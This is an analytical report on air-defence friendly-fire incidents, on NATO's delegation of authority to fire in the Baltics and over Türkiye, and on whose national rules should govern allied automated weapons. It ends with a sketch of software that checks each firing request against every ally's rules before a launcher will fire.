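A system's display can also hide how uncertain its classification is. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, so the computer had already classified the aircraft before they began to assess it. The lack of an IFF reply then seemed to confirm the classification, but the computer used a missing reply as one of its criteria for identifying missiles. Anyone who treated the symbol and the missing reply as separate reasons to fire was therefore counting the same evidence twice.

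Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily. Fear can strengthen it, and the soldiers believed the missile was coming for them. A more useful display might show which criteria the object had met, how many friendly aircraft were nearby, and how long the crew could safely wait for the object to change course. Training could include false alarms often enough for crews to practise rejecting them.

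### What changed after 2003

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended fairly simple fixes, which the Ministry of Defence was putting into effect in May 2004. Every aircraft would exchange an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit would warn of every kind of IFF failure.

The Defense Science Board recommended a working Mode 4 and better sharing of tracks. It also recommended giving operators more oversight and control of what a Patriot battery did, a larger change that would require new software, displays and training. The Army kept updating the software. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported a user test of one version from May 2012 to January 2013, but that test does not establish that friendly aircraft were any safer. By then Patriot's stated mission included defending against aircraft as well as missiles, which made identification harder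 than it had been for crews in 2003.

American forces also acquired Mode 5, a newer form of IFF. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg nevertheless shot down a Navy F/A-18F that was returning to its carrier during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. Both aviators ejected safely. Seck (2025) reported in *Five minutes of chaos* that Navy investigators found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the shootdown.

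According to Norsk Luftvern, the Gettysburg had often failed to display Mode 5 data in the days before, but nobody reported this up the chain of command. The sailors on duty did not know that their IFF was not working, and the captain decided to fire. The Tornado's crew had not known about their aircraft's fault either, so an in-flight check would have to cover both the aircraft and the ship or battery that queries it. The Gettysburg and the jet belonged to the same carrier group, which should have made sharing codes and flight plans easier than it is between countries.

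### Kuwait, March 2026

CENTCOM, the command that runs American operations in the Middle East, gave the official American account in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down the three F-15Es at 11:03 p.m. Washington time on 1 March, just after 7 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and an investigation began.

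"Air defenses" can include fighters as well as ground batteries, though many people at first assumed that a ground battery had fired. On 3 March the Wall Street Journal attributed the loss to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, citing three people familiar with initial reports. One of them, a US official, said that a single pilot had launched three missiles, according to the Journal passage quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited its own unnamed sources, who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and no longer favoured ground fire as the explanation. CENTCOM declined to comment.

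A video that appeared later that week seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes it as probably genuine but unconfirmed. The damage and the short range suggest a heat-seeking missile. The Aviationist points out that the F-15E has no sensor to warn its crew of such missiles, which could explain why one of the jets was flying straight and level when it was hit.

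If a pilot did fire at close range, the normal procedure must have failed. A pilot who gets no friendly IFF reply is supposed to go and look at the aircraft. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a missing reply would not justify firing without some sign of hostile intent.

Kuwaiti forces were on edge after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port on 1 March, and a source told the Journal that radar then showed jets approaching. A former F/A-18 pilot suggested to TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, so that he saw "what he wanted to see", though the former pilot found even this barely plausible. Visual identification has failed before, as in 1994, when two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

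In an interview on Iranian state television on 17 June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed that their low-level raid on an American camp in Kuwait had caused the confusion. The men had an obvious reason to claim credit. Binnie (2026) reported the claim for Janes in *Iran conflict 2026* and noted that the story of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 remained uncorroborated.

The cause still has no official explanation. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote on 24 September that the investigation was still open and that public information did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relies on CENTCOM's statement of 2 March. An inspector general's report in September assessed equipment losses from April to June, after these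 aircraft were lost.

Seven months is not unusually long for such an inquiry. Britain took nearly 14 months to publish its findings on the Tornado. Britain's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* also lists a 14-month inquiry into an American A-10's attack on a British vehicle in 2003. British officials delayed that inquiry to wait for the American report.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | F-15Es, 2026 |
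|---|---|---|---|
| Who fired | A Patriot crew | Patriot; the operators' role is unclear | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot |
| Mistaken for | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile | Unknown, possibly Iranian aircraft |
| State of IFF | Aircraft's transponder faulty, one set of codes missing from the battery | Mode 4 unreliable across the campaign | Unknown |
| Further check | Little access to the wider air picture | Reportedly a second battery, which made the same error | Eyesight, if the video is genuine |
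| Main evidence | A published Board of Inquiry summary | A short summary of a classified report, and a blog | Unnamed officials and an unverified video |

### Does Kuwait show the danger of AI?

Three days after the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presented it as a warning about automated weapons. The article mentioned the report of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 but said the "general consensus" was that a Patriot was responsible. It gave no evidence that machine learning was involved, and said the public might never learn whether software or people were at fault.

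If the reports about the pilot are right, the argument fits the case badly. Kuwait acquired its F/A-18s in the early 1990s, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). The former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that to fire a heat-seeking missile from such a jet, the pilot selects the weapon, the radar locks on to a target almost at once and points the missile at it, and a cue appears when the target is within reach. The missile leaves when the pilot presses the trigger, and the former pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three. This automation helps the pilot hit the target but does not identify whose aircraft it is.

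The comparison with 2003 would be much closer if a Patriot had been launched. Even that would not implicate AI, because the 2003 errors involved criteria that people had programmed into the computer, poor communication links and a doctrine of trusting the computer. Investigators would need evidence of a trained model in the Kuwaiti system before they could blame AI. They might still find one earlier in the chain of events, for instance in software that labelled the approaching jets for a ground controller, but there is no public evidence of this.

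The Tornado inquiry better supports the magazine's broader worry about automated judgment, and the support would be stronger still if a trained model had supplied the criteria. Yet requiring a person to approve each shot would not have saved the Tornado, since soldiers launched that missile, or the F-15Es, if a pilot pressed the trigger. Approval helps only if the person giving it has a reliable way to recognise friendly aircraft and orders to hold fire when that check fails and there is still time for another.

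## How do allies hand a shared commander the power to fire?

Allied governments can agree on rules for using force and then let one commander apply them without asking each capital again. On 1 August 2026 NATO began doing this for the fighter jets that guard Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Baltic ministers say a pilot there no longer has to wait for political approval before shooting down a threatening drone. NATO already relied on rules agreed beforehand for defence against ballistic missiles, because 32 governments can't confer in the few minutes before a missile lands. In both missions the allies have delegated authority to people and keep the exact rules secret.

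### Policing the Baltic skies

The three Baltic states have no fighter jets of their own. Since they joined NATO in 2004, other allies have taken turns sending them, usually for four months at a time. The jets fly from Šiauliai in Lithuania and, since 2014, also from Ämari in Estonia. Until this summer the mission was called Baltic Air Policing. Pilots took off to identify and escort Russian military aircraft near Baltic airspace. *The Ämari Air Base*, by the Estonian Defence Forces, compares this work to guarding a border.

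NATO and national governments split authority over these flights. The North Atlantic Council, where every ally has a seat and all must agree, set the rules of engagement, according to RFE/RL (2025). The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the American general who commands NATO's operations, carried them out. But *NATO’s MIGraine* (2025), an analysis by the Estonian think tank ICDS, says the final decision to use lethal force stayed with the government that had supplied the jets. NATO could therefore send a fighter after an intruder, but that government had to decide whether the pilot could shoot.

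In September 2025 three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent twelve minutes in Estonian airspace, and Italian jets met them. According to Estonian World's *Why NATO held fire on Russian jets*, NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany directed the interception together with Estonia's command centre. If the encounter had turned dangerous, the Italian government would have decided whether to use lethal force, so Estonia's protection depended partly on which ally was on duty. ICDS asked whether the Hungarian government would have made the same decision if its jets had been on duty instead.

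National vetoes did not always keep allied aircraft from firing. Earlier that month, Dutch F-35s under NATO's command and control shot down several drones over Poland, according to SACEUR General Alexus Grynkewich's testimony to American senators, reported by DefenseScoop (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, still complained that differing national rules complicated matters in a crisis, and he told Euronews (2025) that he supported SACEUR's efforts to arrive at one set of rules.

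### From a proposal to a new mission

Grynkewich took his proposals to the allies' ambassadors in early 2026. He wanted to move air defences between countries and set their alert levels without formal approval from each government, according to Politico reporting summarised by DroneXL (2026). The plan would also have added missile defence to the fighter missions on the eastern flank, and officials pressed governments to drop their national caveats. NATO was also rewriting its standing plan for air and missile defence for the first time in decades. Its air commander said the new version should align national plans with the alliance's, in *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for air power.

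Moving a missile battery, putting its crew on alert and ordering it to fire are separate powers. Politico's account dealt mainly with moving and alerting forces. A government could hand over both powers and still insist on approving every shot, so the proposals alone did not show that SACEUR would gain engagement authority.

Allied leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, announced that Baltic air policing would become an air defence mission, in which pilots could destroy "objects that pose a threat" (The Straits Times, *NATO upgrades Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence*). He said the old mission was meant for peacetime and the region was no longer entirely at peace. NATO (2026) did not list the change among the summit's key announcements. Much of the public detail comes from Baltic politicians, who had wanted such a mission for years and had reason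 to present it as a major success.

Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, gave the fullest description, in *ნატოს პილოტებს უფლება მიეცათ, ჩამოაგდონ საჰაერო სივრცის დამრღვევი რუსული თვითმფრინავები*, a report by Radio Tavisupleba, RFE/RL's Georgian service. He said that pilots no longer need to contact a capital and that the command centre gives the instruction. Radar, for example, locates the object, then the pilot identifies it by eye, and someone must confirm that the shot can avoid harm on the ground. After that, Pevkur said, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". The defence newsletter Großwald, which carries this quotation in English in *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, adds that national caveats can still restrict the pilot.

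It is less clear whether the same freedom covers crewed aircraft. Digi24's *NATO anunță că va extinde misiunea de poliție aeriană din regiunea baltică* says that shooting down a drone no longer requires political consultation. Radio Tavisupleba reports that this also applies to military aircraft that pose a threat. Pevkur said that the main difference was the authority given to SACEUR and the pilots, but that he could not give details. In 2025 Grynkewich called shooting down a drone a much easier decision and noted that crewed aircraft carried a greater risk of escalation, so the secret rules may well treat the two differently.

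The new mission began as Turkish F-16s took over from Portuguese fighters at Ämari, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*. In September, Lithuania's defence ministry confirmed the switch from air policing to air defence and said the jets now belonged to a wider mission in which NATO could send air defences more quickly to where they were needed (Daily Baltic, *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August*, 2026). NATO (2026) describes an alliance-wide shift from intercepting aircraft with fighters to a defence that also uses missile batteries, ships and counter-drone equipment.

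Allies may have handed over some of this authority before August. The mission's jets shot down two drones in May and June, and Latvia's defence minister attributed the decision to shoot down the second to NATO command, according to Großwald. The Ankara decision may partly have turned a permission that allies had begun to give case by case into a standing rule.

### From the council to the cockpit

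The table combines NATO's description of its command structure with the accounts of Pevkur, RFE/RL and Großwald.

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| North Atlantic Council | The rules of engagement, by unanimous agreement |
| SACEUR | How to conduct air defence; also holds engagement authority, by Großwald's account |
| Allied Air Command at Ramstein, Germany | How to oversee air defence day and night through three operations centres |
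| Operations centre at Uedem | Which base the fighters take off from, and what instruction the pilot receives |
| Pilot | What the object looks like at close range, and whether to press the trigger once the conditions are met |

NATO confirms that SACEUR is responsible for the conduct of air defence, but its public description does not specify which officer may order fire. Responsibility for a mission does not necessarily include that power. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence described SACEUR as responsible for the conduct of air policing too, at a time when national governments kept the decision to shoot. General policy statements are no more reliable as a guide. In February 2025, NATO (2025) said that allies permanently assign "national authority to defend Allies" to NATO for air and missile defence. Seven months later, by ICDS's account, Rome would still have made the final decision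 on whether to fire over Estonia.

Großwald reports that engagement authority rests with SACEUR and passes through Uedem to the aircraft. This is plausible and fits Pevkur's description, but the newsletter relied on press reports, and NATO has not published the order. It is also unclear how far down the authority goes. Uedem might have to approve each shot, or it might only assign the pilot to an object and leave the rest to the pilot. Pevkur's words fit either arrangement. If Uedem must approve each shot, losing the radio link could leave a pilot without permission to fire.

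NATO also runs operations centres at Torrejón in Spain and Bodø in Norway, whose areas overlap so that one can cover for another. For the new arrangement to survive an attack on Uedem, officers at another centre would need the same delegated authority and the same record of each country's limits.

Governments keep considerable power over the mission:

- They choose whether to send jets, and can attach caveats to how those jets may be used.
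- They defend their own airspace with forces under national command. On 22 January 2026 Sweden and Finland sent up fighters on their own orders in response to Russian aircraft while Uedem sent Italian ones, as Defence Industry Europe's *Allied air forces demonstrate sustained NATO air policing across eastern flank* (2026) reported.
- Each has a vote in the council, and unanimity means that one government can block a change to the rules.

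Caveats could undo much of the change without anyone announcing it. If an ally required its pilots to consult their own government before firing on a crewed aircraft, the old delay would return for those aircraft during that ally's four-month rotation. NATO does not publish the caveats, so outsiders can't tell how often Pevkur's description is fully accurate. Russia may have better information, and could test the mission when the most cautious ally is on duty.

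### What a call to the capital was worth

A target keeps moving while allies consult. On 29 May 2026 a Russian drone flew for about four minutes inside Romanian airspace before it hit an apartment block in Galați and injured two people, according to DroneXL. If a call to a capital took three of those minutes, a drone flying at 50 metres a second would travel 9 kilometres while the pilot waited. A pilot who asked for permission over a forest might receive it over a town, and might then have to let the drone go because the wreckage could kill someone.

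The call provided a limited check. A minister in Rome would normally know no more about an object over Estonia than the officers at Uedem and the pilot beside it, so the minister could add little to its identification. But the minister could weigh whether killing a Russian crew was worth the danger of a wider conflict. Dropping the call therefore matters little when the target is a drone over empty land and much more when it is a crewed jet. American air defence doctrine makes a similar distinction by reserving decisions about enemy aircraft for higher commanders.

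In principle, the council's rules can preserve political restraint without a call. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told parliamentarians in 2025 that the alliance would shoot down a Russian jet only if it posed a real threat, not for an occasional entry into its airspace. He left decisions on the rules of engagement to the military leadership, according to Avionews' *NATO reassures over the shooting down of Russian fighter jets*. His distinction works if officers can recognise a real threat in time. The MiG-31s over Estonia were armed and flew without flight plans, according to DroneXL, while Estonian World stressed that they carried no visible weapons and turned away when NATO fighters confronted them. Two officers applying the same rule could reasonably disagree about whether such a flight was a real threat.

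Großwald's main concern is who would be responsible for a mistake. If a NATO jet shot down the wrong aircraft over Vilnius, the newsletter argues, responsibility would now fall on the alliance's military command instead of a national government. Previously, it would have fallen on the government that supplied the jet, not on Lithuania's, because the supplier made the decision. The newsletter is right that a mistake would now involve more governments. An officer in Germany, acting for an American general under rules that 32 states had approved, might direct a Turkish pilot over Lithuania. Russia could more easily treat the shot as NATO's act. When Türkiye shot down a Russian jet in 2015, by contrast, the dispute was mainly between Moscow and Ankara.

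ICDS had proposed instead that allies agree on a common playbook and delegate full authority to carry it out to the most exposed allies. Estonian ministers would then have decided about shots over Estonia, where the wreckage would fall. They would also have had the strongest reasons to fire early, and every ally might have had to bear the consequences. Giving the authority to SACEUR keeps the decision from resting with either the most frightened government or the most reluctant one, but it gives the people under the wreckage less direct control.

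### Ballistic missiles over Türkiye

A ballistic missile leaves even less time. One that averages 2.5 kilometres a second covers 1,500 kilometres in ten minutes. If radar crews need two minutes to establish its course and an interceptor needs three to reach it, the defenders have five minutes to decide. Thirty-two ambassadors could not assemble in that time, let alone agree, so the council and military planners have to decide beforehand which missiles to engage, which forces may do it and who can give the order.

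NATO funds a shared command system for ballistic missile defence, with a command centre at Ramstein in Germany, while individual allies provide the radars and interceptors. NATO's *Ballistic missile defence* (2026) lists an American radar at Kürecik in Türkiye, American interceptor sites in Romania and Poland, and American Aegis warships based at Rota in Spain. A launch can therefore depend on an American weapon, a radar in Türkiye and a command centre in Germany. NATO does not publish the firing rules for such a launch.

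Allied forces used the system four times in March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. On 4 March, Türkiye's defence ministry said that NATO units in the eastern Mediterranean had destroyed an Iranian missile heading for Turkish airspace after crossing Iraq and Syria. Part of the interceptor fell in the Dörtyol district of Hatay province without hurting anyone, according to Business Today's *Turkey says NATO defences intercept Iranian ballistic missile headed for its airspace* (2026). On 9 March the ministry again credited NATO units there with shooting down a missile, as Defense News' *NATO defenses shoot down ballistic missile in Turkey* (2026) reported. This missile had already entered Turkish airspace, and fragments fell on empty land in Gaziantep.

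The ministry also reported interceptions on 13 and 30 March. It attributed the 30 March interception to allied forces in the same area, according to Shafaq News' *NATO intercepts Iranian missile over Turkiye* (2026). The announcements of 4 and 9 March did not name the ship, the weapon or the country that fired. American Aegis ships are built for such interceptions, but that does not show that one of them fired.

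Who authorised the launches is not public either. The best clue is the order to raise readiness that followed. According to SHAPE's *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026), a statement from SACEUR's headquarters, NATO's air commander raised the readiness of missile defences across the alliance on 4 March, SACEUR agreed to keep it there, and the council discussed the matter the following day. In NATO's own timeline, SACEUR gave the order. On either account, officers acted and governments discussed it afterwards. That sequence concerns readiness rather than the launches, but the launches had to happen faster. NATO (2026) reported that when the council met, Rutte praised SACEUR and the personnel involved, and the allies condemned Iran's targeting of Türkiye.

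Iran denied that it had targeted Türkiye. Kurdistan24's *NATO Intercepts Iranian Ballistic Missile in Turkish Airspace, Türkiye's Defense Ministry Says* noted that, after the second interception, Turkish officials did not say whether the missile had been meant for a target in the country or had strayed. The defenders could shoot it down without settling that question, as with a ship's Phalanx gun.

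Allies can in some ways give advance permission to fire more easily for a ballistic missile than for an unidentified object over Lithuania. Radars can follow the missile for hundreds of kilometres, and no airliner flies a similar path. The object over Lithuania could be a lost drone from either side of the war in Ukraine, a private aeroplane or a Russian jet. But a commander can't assume that everything labelled a ballistic missile is one. In 2003 an American Patriot battery gave that label to a US Navy fighter. Permission that relies on tracking a missile from near its launch point should not automatically extend to a battery that can track only the last part of the flight.

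### If a machine held the last step

NATO is bringing AI into the work that precedes a decision to fire. The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative would use AI to link allied sensors and drones along the alliance's eastern border, but officials say humans will choose the targets. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), NATO leaders said they were developing a transatlantic "warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models. The alliance's 2025 policy also describes machine learning as a possible way to combine readings from many sensors into one picture of the sky.

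If that software wrongly labels a light aeroplane as a drone, a pilot can still fly alongside and look. The new air defence mission also includes ground-based missile batteries, whose crews may depend on their screens as heavily as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did.

Under Pevkur's procedure, a pilot takes the last step in the Baltic. People also held the authority for the interceptions over Türkiye, but no public account establishes whether a crew member triggered each launch or had set the weapon to fire automatically.

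If the Baltic allies let a machine make the final decision to fire, they would have to write down much of what they now leave to the pilot's judgment. Grynkewich has said that before shooting down a drone, a commander has to consider where it is, what is underneath it, the risk to the population and what it is threatening. A machine would need a map of where people are, a prediction of where wreckage will land, and a limit on the acceptable danger, such as one chance in 10,000 that debris kills someone. Thirty-two governments can agree that a shot must avoid harm on the ground without discovering, until engineers ask for a specific limit, that some of them would accept ten times as much risk as others.

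If radar suggests a drone but a pilot sees a person inside a small aircraft, the pilot can hold fire and report it. To match that caution, a machine would have to hold fire and call an officer whenever an object fitted none of its rules. That would bring back part of the delay the allies removed in August, though the call would go to Uedem rather than to a capital.

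## Whose rules apply when allies share one automated system?

Allies have no general rule for deciding whose limits apply to a shared automated system. Each state normally limits what its own forces may do, which works as long as someone from that state has time to refuse. A system that joins one ally's radar to another's launcher may fire before anyone can refuse, so the allies would have to decide beforehand whose national threshold governs each kind of target. A national threshold is the set of conditions, including the amount of human approval, that a state requires before it allows force. Always applying the strictest threshold can leave the allies with no defence against a fast missile.

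### Connected machines, separate authority

In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026), an independent researcher in Washington, argues that NATO has learned to connect its members' autonomous systems but has not settled the authority under which those systems act together. Oktenli credits the alliance with an implementation plan for autonomy, six principles of responsible use and regular exercises in connecting equipment. The principles require each member's systems to be lawful, accountable and governable, but they do not determine which member prevails when two connected systems act in the same second and their governments' thresholds differ.

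His example is an attack carried out by several machines. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, strikes without approval. A person confirms a follow-up strike, and a decoy draws fire from air defences so that another autonomous system can destroy them. If several allies supply the parts, one may require a person to authorise each engagement, another may permit automatic attack inside an agreed area, and a third may regard the same action as routine self-defence. A cautious ally could discover afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbid. Responsibility might fall on the state that owned the weapon, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured the network, and nobody has decided in advance which.

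*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* had already warned in 2020 that faster warfare would leave leaders less time and strain allies' process for deciding to use force. The headquarters of the U.S. Air Force still treats the problem as an open research question, asking in Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* how a coalition that constantly rearranges its sensors and weapons would account for different national rules.

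Oktenli doubts that a coalition's commander can settle such conflicts, because these systems are meant to act faster than a commander can deliberate, and NATO's targeting process is built around pauses for a commander's decision. But a commander can also decide before the attack. NATO's governments had already agreed on rules for defence against ballistic missiles and, weeks before his article appeared, for the fighters over the Baltic states, so his claim that the alliance has no common answer is too strong for those missions. However, these rules give authority to people and leave national caveats in place, so they do not settle what a shared automated system should do.

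### German and American policy

Oktenli says the disagreement between allies is documented, and his main evidence is a contrast between Germany and the United States. By his account, Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejects lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and commits the government to seeking an international ban. The Pentagon instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

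He describes the American directive correctly, but it mainly governs how the Pentagon designs and approves weapons, and it doesn't set a threshold for when to fire a particular shot. The U.S. Department of Defense leaves that to other orders, requiring people who use these weapons to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and "applicable rules of engagement". An American crew could therefore work under a strict coalition rule without breaching the directive.

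The German evidence is weaker. It comes from a coalition agreement, which is a political programme, and the government that signed it left office in 2025. Even in Oktenli's summary, the agreement rejects only weapons that are entirely outside human control. It does not require a person to approve every shot, so both governments could accept a supervised automatic gun aimed at missiles. The two documents show different attitudes to a category of weapon, but they do not show two thresholds in conflict over the same target. Evidence of such a conflict would be in rules of engagement and caveats, which governments mostly keep secret.

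American thresholds may be moving further from those of cautious allies. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says fast warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise such systems now. But the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

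Oktenli probably also overstates how well allied machines work together. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal*, European forces use many command systems, sometimes several within one country. NATO's Link 16 network lets them share finished tracks but not raw radar echoes. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* also finds that allied data is fragmented and selectively shared.

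Poor connections make a fully shared automated system less likely for now, but allies' differing thresholds are still a problem. If state A wants its officer to examine the evidence before a shot, but that evidence comes from state B's radar over Link 16, the officer sees only B's conclusion and can't check the radar returns behind it. The officer is then in the loop but may have little evidence to judge.

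### One missile, five rules

Suppose three states, A, B and C, defend a base together. A requires a person to approve each shot, B permits automatic fire inside a declared zone, and C treats a shot at an incoming missile as self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. The launcher belongs to B and stands on A's territory, inside the declared zone. C leads the coalition, and all three states have troops at the base. A missile will arrive in 29 seconds, but A's approval takes 40 seconds.

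| Rule | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest threshold | The system waits for A's approval, and the missile hits | B and C lose a defence that their own rules allow |
| Owner of the weapon | B's threshold applies, and the launcher fires automatically | A hosts a shot that its own forces could not have taken |
| State whose territory it is | A's threshold applies, and the missile hits | The same launcher could have fired from across the border |
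| Lead nation | C's threshold applies, and the launcher fires in self-defence | C's claim would be weaker if only A's troops were at the base |
| Unanimous consent | A's answer comes too late, and the missile hits | Any state can block a shot by answering slowly |

The missile gets through whenever A's threshold applies. If A owned the launcher and it stood on B's territory, the results under the owner and territory rules would swap. The owner, territory and lead-nation rules are not inherently more or less cautious, because the outcome depends on which state fills the role. A coalition that adopted one of them could change the effective threshold by moving a launcher or replacing a commander.

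Ownership can also be unclear. Air University asks what legally defines the "nationality" of an autonomous system. It cites a 2025 thesis by Lars Okmark, which found that maritime law gives no clear basis for the nationality of a ship without a crew. If allies build a system jointly, they also need to agree on who counts as the owner before they can apply the owner rule.

Unanimous consent becomes less practical as a coalition grows, even against slower targets. If each state answers in time in 95 per cent of cases, and their delays are unrelated, three states will all answer in time in about 86 per cent of cases, and all 32 NATO members in about 19 per cent. Unanimity works much better when governments consent before the mission.

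### Testing the strictest threshold

Under Oktenli's proposal, each state would declare its threshold in machine-readable form. The shared system would apply the most restrictive threshold by default and log which threshold it applied at the moment of action. Coalition exercises would include simulated disagreements.

Declaring the thresholds, keeping a log and rehearsing would help under any of the five rules. Applying the strictest one is harder to justify. In the example, the interceptor has to launch about 18 seconds after detection, so A's approval would come 22 seconds too late. A could give an officer posted beside the operators the authority to answer within ten seconds. That would restore the defence but leave the officer very little time to question the track.

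"Strictest" also has no single meaning when thresholds limit different things. A is strict about approval, B about place and C about purpose. Suppose a slower missile heads for an empty fuel depot, and A's officer has time to approve a shot. A would fire. B would not, because the depot is outside its zone, and C might not, because no unit is in danger. Combining all three limits produces a tighter rule than any of the three governments wrote. A system that followed it would hold fire even though A, the strictest state in the first example, had agreed to shoot.

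The most practical reply is to set a separate threshold for each class of target. A coalition can require approval for every shot at a crewed aircraft while letting the system fire automatically at missiles. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* proposes a version for coalitions in the Indo-Pacific, in which a strike order is valid only if enough states have digitally signed it. Intercepting a confirmed incoming threat would require one signature. Attacks on categories of target that members had vetted beforehand could require a majority, and anything else could require unanimity.

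In the example, B could sign alone and the launcher would fire. But A would have agreed beforehand to accept B's signature, and so would have lowered its own threshold for missiles. A's government might reasonably do that, but it should make the choice openly so that it does not discover the exception after a shot.

*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025) goes further. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, wants a "command rheostat" that tightens or loosens authority according to the target and the situation. People would keep close control of strikes that could lead to nuclear war, while machines might attack enemy artillery or missile systems with no one directly involved. He points out that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011 and would face hundreds in a major war. Hart advises the technology company Oracle and recommends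 large-scale cloud computing, so he has a commercial interest in part of the solution. He also leaves open who controls the rheostat when allies disagree. In his scenario, a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish troops keep fighting together after losing contact with headquarters. Their three national thresholds could then conflict, with no one available to settle the disagreement.

Oktenli has himself supported graded authority. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he would let systems gather data or change position on their own but require a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait for a limited period and abort if no approval came. Aborting by default suits a strike on a building, since the commander can usually try again, but with an incoming missile it means accepting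 the hit. The default therefore has to vary with the class of target, as the threshold does.

Separate thresholds make correct classification more important, as the loss of the British Tornado in 2003 showed. A could guard against a wrong label by attaching conditions to its exception, such as requiring that the object be faster than any friendly aircraft in the area and that two different kinds of sensor agree.

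Lost communications raise a similar problem. Under Geopolitical Monitor's proposal, a weapon that can't reach the partners falls back to the most conservative limit in its standing permission. An attacker could jam the link before firing missiles, and the weapon would defend the base only if its standing permission let it intercept them without outside confirmation.

### Caveats and vetoes

Coalitions already manage different thresholds, mostly by letting each state withhold its own contribution. Before the mission, states set limits on the use of their forces, known as national caveats. During the mission, a state often keeps a senior officer at headquarters, known as a red card holder, who can refuse a task that conflicts with the state's law or orders. The refusal usually keeps only that state's forces out of the task, and the commander may give the target to another ally. In some operations,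 governments have also been able to veto a target for the whole coalition.

A sixth answer to the example is for A to opt out while B fires. This works if B can complete the shot alone, but if A's radar supplies the only track, A's refusal vetoes the launch. Planners who want to preserve both A's right to refuse and B's defence therefore need a second source of tracking data.

An article on The Cove illustrates how little time a national officer may have. A partner's analysts, whom the Australian commander has never met, have spent sixteen hours building the case for a target. When the partner's AI model recommends the target, the commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the commander's legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. According to the article, no published Australian doctrine specifies which,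 and in practice Australian commanders follow whichever standard the partner built into the tool.

The article proposes a short script for the legal officer to check whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and whether Australian rules authorise the strike regardless of the partner's standard. It also proposes a second authority for some recommendations from partners, and a warning when the model has been updated recently. The officer may be able to complete these checks in ninety seconds, but not in eighteen. For missile defence, the national officer would have to do most of this work before the attack, by examining the classes of target and the tests behind them.

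A veto can also come too late to matter much. If B's software reduces thousands of objects to ten recommended targets, A's officer can reject some of the ten but never sees what the software left out or why. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* urges allied governments to agree which judgments to leave to humans before they fully integrate such systems.

### Writing national rules into software

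Several proposals would check a system's authority while it runs. Their details differ, but a check for a shared weapon might work like this:

1. The AI model or weapon program proposes an action.
2. Separate software turns the proposal into a standard description of the target, place, weapon and evidence.
3. That software compares the description with each state's current rules and the situation at that moment.
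4. It permits the action, refuses it or refers it to a named officer.
5. The launcher accepts a firing command only with a valid permit.
6. The software records the rules, the evidence and the result.

Ordinary access-control software determines who may use a capability under a given policy, regardless of the particular action. *Faramesh* (2026), a paper on controlling general AI agents, argues that autonomous systems also need a check on each action and the conditions when it takes place. For example, an officer may be entitled to use a launcher all night, but permission to fire at one track has to lapse if that track turns out to be an airliner.

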